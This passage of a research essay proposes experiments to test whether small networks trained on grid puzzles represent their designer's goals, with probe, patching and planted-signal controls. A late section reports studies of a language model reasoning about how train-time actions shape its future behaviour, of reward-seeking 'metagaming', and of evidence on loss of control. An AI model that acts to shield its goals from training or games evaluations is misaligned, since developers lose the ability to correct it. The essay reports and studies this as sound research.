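where r_t is now its position at time t. A network that receives two positions and predicts the third may well keep all three in its activations. A linear probe can then combine them into an approximate force, even if the network never computed one. This doesn't explain why probes could also read the strength of the force, which isn't a linear combination of positions. Still, Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so their result doesn't show that a network with a short context would reuse the law.

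Context length may matter in the same way when a network is trained on a designer's tasks. A network with many of the teacher's puzzles in context can predict the next one by tallying the earlier ones, much as the planetary network continued a curve. A shorter context makes the tally less useful, but it also removes most of the evidence about which teacher is setting the puzzles.

### Laws that the training data never state

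*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests on networks with even narrower training. Each network learned a single operation on a finite set; the set and its operation form a group. The simplest kind is addition on a clock face, where 70 + 50 = 20 if the clock has 100 hours. The networks received only pairs of elements and their results, but these results obey general laws. On the clock, the order of the two numbers makes no difference (commutativity), and adding zero changes nothing (zero is the identity element).

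To test for commutativity, Kvinge and colleagues left one number, x, out of training and then tested the networks on sums that included it. A network that has learned the law should give the same answer to x + 37 and 37 + x, even if the answer is wrong. The networks' answers to the two orderings matched more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses, but far from always. A network could also produce matches without having learned the law, because a transformer represents a number in much the same way in either position, which makes its representations of the two sums similar from the start. Kvinge and colleagues call the evidence for commutativity weak when each test is taken alone.

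No network reliably answered x + 0 = x when x was a number it had never received as an input during training. A person could answer by copying the symbol, but the networks had to learn a separate connection between each number as an input and the same number as an answer, and they had no chance to learn it for x. The failure is therefore poor evidence that they had learned nothing special about zero.

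Linear probes also detected whether both numbers in a sum belonged to certain subgroups, such as the even hours on the clock. In the simpler networks, a probe could do this from the raw input by learning which numbers belong to the subgroup, so its success on the activations must be compared with its success on the input.

Clock arithmetic does not involve a designer's goals, but the problem that caused the failure with zero could also affect tests that do. If a held-out puzzle uses a colour the network has never received as input, the network may fail no matter how well it has learned the rule.

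### The rule the puzzle's author intended

Someone wrote each ConceptARC puzzle with a particular rule in mind, so these tests come closer to measuring whether a model represents a designer's goals. A solver can still reach the right grid by a different rule. To check for this, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, asked large pretrained models to state their rule as well as give the answer. On text versions of the puzzles, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on surface shortcuts more often than people's did. On image versions, accuracy fell sharply, although the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate how well a model grasps the intended rule. Stated rules can also mislead, since a model may describe one rule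 and use another.

Small networks trained only on puzzles can't state a rule, so the experimenter has to infer it from their answers. VARC's scores don't distinguish learning the intended rule from learning a shortcut, because the same programs generated its training and test grids, and a shortcut that works on one set will usually work on the other.

Those programs could produce better tests if an experimenter varied the parts of each puzzle separately. For the containment puzzles, two test grids would be enough to separate three candidate rules:

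| Test grid | "Recolour small objects" | "Recolour what has yellow on all four sides" | "Recolour what is enclosed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large object inside a frame, small one outside | Small object changes | Large object changes | Large object changes |
| Large object in the middle of an open yellow spiral | Nothing changes | Object changes | Nothing changes |

A network that gives the last column's answers on both grids has passed a harder test than either grid alone. But if it fails on the spiral, the reason may be that its training data contained no spirals. The experimenter could check this by including spirals in other training puzzles where enclosure doesn't matter.

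Passing both tests would be good evidence that the network had learned containment, but not that it represents the teacher's goal. A test for the goal needs two candidate goals that predict different next puzzles.

Suppose the training stream could have come from a designer who wants to teach containment or from one who just likes yellow frames. If yellow frames become unavailable and the remaining options are a blue enclosure and yellow stripes, the first designer would choose the enclosure and the second would probably choose the stripes. A network that predicts the enclosure has learned more than how often yellow appears, but it may have learned only that closed shapes are common.

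## A full experimental design and how to read its results

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to directly test whether a domain-trained model represents its task designer's goals. Some researchers, including Kobayashi and colleagues, have come close by studying agents whose moves are in the data. Others give the learner a ready-made model of the person it learns from. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer really wants. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), an artificial learner infers a demonstrator's goal. Both papers build the inference into the learner, so their results can't show whether training alone would produce it.

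*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes the closest training setup, in which a small transformer was trained from scratch on contexts of 21 tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, and all the weights in one context clustered around the same number, μ, which changed from context to context. The network received 50 examples from each of the first 20 tasks and then had to predict outputs for the last one. When μ was in the range used in training, the network's predictions closely matched those of a statistical method that was given the data-generating process and had to infer only μ.

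So a small network can work out what the tasks in a context have in common and apply it to a new task. But μ came from a random number generator, so it wasn't anyone's goal. Training also rewarded the network only for answers within the last task, not for predicting which task would come next.

### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal. It keeps the many tasks per context but has the network predict a designer's choices.

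Each context holds twelve grid puzzles. Before each puzzle, the network receives a menu of eight candidates and predicts which one the source will pick. It then receives the pick and solves that puzzle, so it also learns what the puzzles require. If each candidate is a pair of 6 × 6 grids, before and after a change, a menu takes 576 cells and a whole context about 7,800, which a small transformer can handle.

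The eight candidate puzzles form four pairs, one each for the concepts of containment, counting, symmetry, and above and below. The puzzles in a pair look alike, but only one teaches the concept. For example, both containment puzzles have a yellow frame, but a solver can get one right from the colours alone.

Three kinds of source do the picking, each in a third of the contexts:

- **Purposeful sources** have one of four hidden goals, which is for a learner to master one of the concepts. The goal stays the same for the whole context. The source picks the puzzle that best teaches the concept 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the other seven at random.
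- **Random sources** copy the task frequencies of a purposeful source. A containment source picks a framed puzzle 74% of the time, so its random counterpart does too, but it is equally likely to pick either of the two.
- **Replay sources** take menus and picks from purposeful contexts and shuffle them across contexts. Most of the picks served a goal when the purposeful sources made them, but the twelve picks in a context no longer serve the same one.

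To decide which puzzle "best teaches" a concept, the experimenter trains a separate small learner on each kind of puzzle beforehand and measures how much its score improves on an exam in that concept. A purposeful source picks whatever raises the exam score, and it chooses frames only for their effect on that score.

The random sources pick puzzles in a consistent way, but regardless of what the puzzles teach. Most of the replay sources' picks teach something, but they don't serve a single goal. A control that changes only how the items in a context relate to one another has some precedent. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) trained the same two-layer transformer on three kinds of data that matched at each position and differed only in the correlations between positions. The networks learned to weigh repeated instructions differently, so even a very small transformer can learn this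 kind of structure.

The table gives the calculated average loss per pick on ordinary menus for an ideal predictor that already knows which kind of source it faces. Guessing among the eight candidates would give a loss of 3 bits.

| Source | Loss if it ignores earlier picks (bits) | Loss if it uses them (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 2.66 | 1.89 |
| Random | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Replay | 2.66 | 2.66 |

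A network that also has to infer the kind of source loses at most another log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits over the whole context, or 0.13 bits per pick. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) includes an experiment with a similar mixture, where the ideal prediction averages over several families of hidden source.

### The new menus

On ordinary menus, a source that wants to teach containment and a source that likes frames often make the same choice. The new menus separate them, much as Woodward swapped toys to separate an infant's expectations about a toy from those about a place. Each new menu includes two framed puzzles that don't teach containment and another puzzle that teaches it with a closed ring of mixed colours instead of a frame.

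The experimenter shows the same new menu after each of two openings. After a purposeful containment opening, an ideal predictor that has identified the source gives the ring puzzle a 70% probability. After an opening from the random counterpart, it gives the ring about 4% and the two frames a combined 74%. The openings contain the same number of frames on average, so a network that only counts frames will make the same prediction after both.

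The openings contain enough evidence to tell the two sources apart. A containment source has a 70% chance of picking the framed puzzle that teaches, compared with 37% for its random counterpart. Eight such picks in a row therefore raise the odds of purpose over habit by a factor of (0.70/0.37)⁸, or about 160.

The test is fair only if training has already covered its components. Training should include solving ring puzzles outside the menus, and examples in which the counting and symmetry sources lose their usual kind of puzzle. The only new thing in the test is then a containment source without useful frames.

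### What to measure

Prediction loss is the easiest measure and the weakest. A network could count the frames, learn separately that most sources prefer puzzles that teach something, and multiply the two probabilities. Its loss on purposeful contexts would be about 2.06 bits, hardly distinguishable from the ideal figure once we allow for uncertainty about the kind of source. Comparing its loss on purposeful and replay contexts would at least show whether the network uses earlier picks.

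The probe should predict the ideal belief about the source, with five possible answers: the four goals and "no single goal". The experimenter can train it on the network's activations at a separator token just before each menu. This token is the same in every context, so its identity carries no information about the answer. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) similarly probed a language model for what users intended by their messages, reading the activations at a point where the text was identical for both intents. It estimated chance performance by training probes on shuffled labels. The designer experiment needs shuffled labels too, along with control networks trained only on random or replay contexts.

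For the causal intervention, called patching, the experimenter copies the activations that encode a belief in symmetry from one context into a context with a containment source. Because the source is a program, the experimenter can also change its goal to symmetry, run it on the same menu, and compare its choices with the patched network's predictions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes a similar check on simulated agents. The researchers edited the model's representation of an agent's mental state, put the simulator in the same state, and measured how often the edited model and the simulator arrived at the same goal.

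A patch needs to be compared with no patch and with a patch that uses random features. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's position in their street network, the network chose the intended turn in 93.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% when they used the features of random intersections. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) further requires that an edit to a network that simulates an environment start the intended course of events, not just change the next output. The equivalent test here is to let the patched network generate its own picks for the rest of the context and check that they keep serving symmetry.

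The experimenter also has to train several networks per condition, each with different starting weights.

### Which results would support which claims

The planted variable in this table is a positive control, a hidden preference that the experimenter adds to the data to check whether the test can detect anything.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing differs from the controls, and the test misses the planted variable | None |
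| Nothing differs from the controls, but the test finds the planted variable | The network probably doesn't represent a goal that affects picks this strongly |
| Loss is lower on purposeful contexts than on replay, but the probe fails | The network uses earlier picks in some unknown form |
| The probe succeeds, but patching has no specific effect | The activations carry information about the goal |
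| The probe and patching succeed, but the network predicts frames on the new menus | The network uses a generator parameter, such as the share of frames |
| The network predicts the ring only after purposeful openings, but patching fails | Its predictions depend on what the picks teach, but how it represents this is unknown |
| The probe and patching succeed, and the network predicts the ring only after purposeful openings | The network represents the goal separately from the usual means |

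Even the last result wouldn't show that the network represents a designer with beliefs, because these sources have no beliefs. It would also be weak evidence about ordinary networks, which have a single designer whose goal never varies.

### Positives that mislead

A probe can succeed on a variable the network barely uses. *They Infer What You Meant* found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, represented users' intent more reliably than it acted on it. The designer experiment could easily produce a similar result, because the network's activations must carry a good deal of information about earlier picks for it to predict anything. This is why a successful probe counts as weak evidence in the table unless patching also works.

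Patching can mislead too. Suppose the network stores four tables of habits, one for each goal, and mixes their predictions according to how well each fits the picks so far:

P(pick | menu, earlier picks) = Σ_k P(pick | menu, k) · P(k | earlier picks)

Here k is just a number from 1 to 4. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer's hidden states can support this kind of lookup and mixing under certain conditions, and describes it as how a network handles memorized tasks. A probe would recover k almost perfectly, and patching k from 1 to 3 would change the predictions exactly as planned, but k might represent only "the source that likes frames".

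If a probe trained on purposeful contexts also confidently labels frame-heavy random contexts "containment", it has probably found a frequency label. A more demanding version would replace the four goals with several hundred, each a different weighting of many skills, and keep some weightings out of training so that the network has no stored table for the goals in the test.

The new menus are harder to pass without representing the goal, but a network could still pass them with a simple enough rule. It might have learned that containment sources favour any closed line around an object, which includes a ring. This problem comes from the designer as much as from the network. If a short rule reproduces everything the designer does, a network that learns the rule will predict perfectly, and no behavioural test will separate the rule from the goal.

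The experimenter can look for such rules before training the main network. One way is to fit simple predictors, such as decision trees that use colours, shapes and counts, to the purposeful picks, and keep only the new menus on which all of them fail. The more varied the means of teaching containment, the longer a rule has to be to cover them, and the less plausible it is that the network learned a list. But there is no sharp line between following a rule and representing the goal, because representing the goal may just amount to following a rule that picks, on any menu, whatever would most improve a learner's grasp of containment.

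*Beliefs in feedback* proves that any joint process can be described as interacting agents, so finding separate, editable parts in the model for the source and the puzzles also would not settle whether it represents the designer's goals.

### Nulls that mislead

The most basic way to get a false null is to train on only one goal, because a probe can't detect a variable that never changes. A false null can also happen more subtly, when the goal varies in the experimenter's records but the picks don't vary with it, for instance because most menus include one puzzle that teaches all four concepts.

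The picks may also carry too little information. At 70% consistency, each pick carries about 0.94 bits about the goal. If the observer knows the source is purposeful, two consecutive picks that best teach containment raise the probability that containment is the goal from 25% to 99%. At 25% consistency, each pick carries only 0.07 bits. By the information-gain formula, a network that ignored the goal would then lose almost nothing over twelve tasks, so a null result would be unsurprising even for a very capable network.

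A null result may also occur because the goal is represented in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets out a rule for studies of how language models explain themselves that a failed edit is evidence only about that edit, at that location, on that output and at that strength.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the location matters. The paper tested a method for checking whether features matter to a language model. As a positive control, the researchers removed a direction that should have affected the model's prediction of a certain concept, and recorded how often the method detected it.

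| Model and layer | Control detected | Control had the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

In 93% of those cases, removing the direction hurt the prediction of the concept less than it hurt other predictions. The control itself had failed, so the 7% does not measure the method's sensitivity, and the researchers relied on the control only for the smaller model. A planted signal needs its own check that it works as intended.

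Finally, the network may be too small. If it can't solve ring puzzles, it can't tell that they teach containment, and it will fail the new menus whatever it has inferred about the source. The experimenter should confirm that the network solves ring puzzles and repeat the experiment at several sizes. Even then, a network can represent the right variable and use it badly under new conditions, as Mittal and colleagues found.

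The general problem came up in a comment on *Sticky goals*, an older proposal about an agent's own goals rather than its designer's. *Sticky goals* suggested training an agent in the game Minecraft to build houses out of diamonds, retraining it only to collect diamonds, and then checking whether it still wanted to build houses. The commenter wanted separate evidence that anything at all carries over from the first training to the second. Without that evidence, if the agent stopped building houses, the reason might be that nothing carries over, rather than anything specific to goals.

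### A planted variable of known strength

The positive control has to go through the same steps as the goal, in the same network. Jerpelea planted a hidden variable in text, and the same idea works with menus.

The experimenter gives each of the eight candidates a tag of a different colour, unrelated to the puzzle. In a fourth, smaller set of contexts, the source prefers one of four tag colours and ignores the puzzles. If it follows the preference 70% of the time, each pick carries exactly as much information about the preferred tag as a purposeful pick carries about the goal. The experimenter can then weaken the preference in steps to find how weak it can get before the test stops working.

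| Picks that follow the preference | Information per pick (bits) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 35% | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.07 |

The tags also appear on the new menus. If the network can't transfer a preference for green tags to them, its failure to transfer a goal is very weak evidence that it doesn't represent one.

The strength of a planted signal affects whether a test can detect it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a null result about whether certain descriptions of a network in training improve predictions of its response. The researchers then injected a known signal at increasing strengths and reran the analysis each time. Detection became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real descriptions, so the null result does not rule out weaker signals. A designer experiment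 could likewise detect strong tag preferences but miss a goal that influences picks only slightly.

*SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing genetic sequences, repeats every analysis on shuffled labels, where it should find nothing, and on labels simulated from five real features, where it should recover those five. Both controls would suit the designer experiment. The experimenter should also fix the pass marks in advance. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers required their estimator to return about 2 for one planted signal and above 3 for another before they read any real results, and it returned 2.00 and 4.00.

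Passing these controls isn't enough if the sample is too small. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio, found no effect in individual participants even though its controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper recommends calculating sensitivity from the variation in the actual measurements, because using a textbook figure can make the estimated sample size wrong by a factor of ten. Here, that means measuring how much results vary between networks with different starting weights before deciding how many to train.

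### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose a researcher starts out 30% confident that networks trained this way represent the goal. The test gives a false positive 10% of the time, and it detects a fraction d of true cases. After a null, the probability is

P(goal | null) = 0.3(1 − d) / (0.3(1 − d) + 0.7 × 0.9)

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on d.

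| Share of true cases the test detects | Probability after a null | Probability after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a test detects 80% of true cases, a null result is good evidence that the network doesn't represent the goal. If it detects 30%, a null result only lowers the estimated probability that the network represents the goal from 0.30 to 0.25. If it detects 10%, a positive result is equally likely whether or not the network represents the goal, so neither a positive nor a null result is evidence.

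Estimating d from the planted variable probably gives too high a value, because a preference for green tags is easier to learn than a preference for whatever teaches containment. If the test finds the tag preference in 80% of networks, its detection rate for goals might be only 50%, and a null result should then lower the estimate to 0.19 rather than 0.09. A planted preference that depended on a more complicated property of the puzzles would give a better estimate of d.

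The strength of evidence from a positive result depends just as heavily on the false-positive rate. If frequency labels and simple rules produce false positives 30% of the time, a positive from an otherwise good test (d = 80%) raises the probability only to 0.53. The random sources and screened menus are therefore worth more than a larger sample, which would only measure the same error more precisely. Likewise, repeating a null with the same weak probe adds little, because if the probe missed the goal the first time, it will probably miss it again for the same reason.

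### Why GLM-5.3 is a different case

General language models already reason about the people who train them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) describes GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoning that if it misbehaves now, training could reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely later. Højmark and Newman didn't try to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in environments that don't mention training. In their examples, the model seems to believe that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers intended.

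This may be a representation of a designer's goals, but it isn't evidence about networks trained only on puzzles. A general language model has been trained on text about developers, reinforcement learning and attempts to train models to behave well, so it can recognise its own situation from those descriptions. A network trained only on coloured grids would have to form a concept of a designer from the choice of puzzles alone.

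Researchers can also study a language model through text, which they could not do with a domain-trained model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains a language model on synthetic documents to give it a belief about how a grader works, and compares its behaviour with that of a copy given a different belief. This method would not work on a puzzle network, which cannot read documents. GLM-5.3 also writes out its reasoning in words, which is how Højmark and Newman noticed the pattern.

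Some of this could arguably carry over to puzzle networks. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", or reasoning about evaluation and training, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has also observed elaborate metagaming in a model by the end of its reinforcement learning. Researchers can train puzzle networks with reinforcement learning too, so perhaps these networks would also learn to model whoever sets the rewards. However, the models in these observations had learned from text before reinforcement learning began, so the observations can't separate the effects of the two. Separating them would require a network trained from scratch without text.

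The evidence is disputed even for language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 on whether models understand their own situation, and finds conflicting results. For example, a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it, and one that describes its own behaviour may be repeating a learned response. The GLM-5.3 transcripts are harder to explain by memorised benchmarks, but the model may still be repeating a learned way of talking about training.

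### From toy designers to human ones

Each source in the proposed experiment is a very simple designer, with one fixed goal and exact information about how much every puzzle teaches. A network could represent such a source's goal and still fail to represent a person's goals.

Letting the designer respond to the learner would make it more realistic. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes a program that picks tasks for a student network based on the student's scores, because it can't observe the student's internal state. Its goal is for the student to succeed at a final task in as few training steps as possible. If such a program picked the tasks, the stream should include the student's answers, so that the network can learn what the program is responding to.

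A teacher that relies on scores can also be wrong about the student, which makes it possible to test whether the network represents the teacher's beliefs. The experimenter could give the teacher a false report that the student has mastered containment, include both the report and the student's actual mistakes in the stream, and check whether the network predicts that the teacher will move on. The network could pass by learning to follow the report and ignore the student's answers, so it would also have to predict correctly when the teacher learns about the student in a way the network hasn't seen before.

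People differ from programs in their goals as well as their knowledge. The toy source's goal is its scoring rule, but *Inverse Reward Design* starts from the observation that what a designer writes down is usually a proxy, chosen with particular situations in mind. A human teacher's puzzles may be an equally rough guide to the teacher's goal, and there may be no correct label for a probe to predict.

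The experimenter can get around this by assigning the goals. Each volunteer would receive one of the four goals and pick puzzles from the menus, with a bonus if a learner then did well on the exam. But a million training contexts would require twelve million picks, far too many to collect from volunteers. It would be more practical to train the network on many different programs and then test it, without further training, on contexts that people chose.

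If the model's predictions for human designers respond to their goals on the new menus, it has learned something more general than one program's rule. If they don't, the reason may just be that people have habits in picking examples that no program in training had, such as the clusters of similar examples that Ouyang and Frank found when people taught rules about strings. A third group of contexts, from programs that imitate those habits without any goal, would help show whether the habits are the reason.

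Some of a human designer's choices would still be missing from the data. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes a framework in which the teacher chooses the learner's training data, its loss function and the range of solutions open to it. People who build networks make all of these choices, usually with the same goal in mind, but only their choice of tasks shows up in the data the network predicts.
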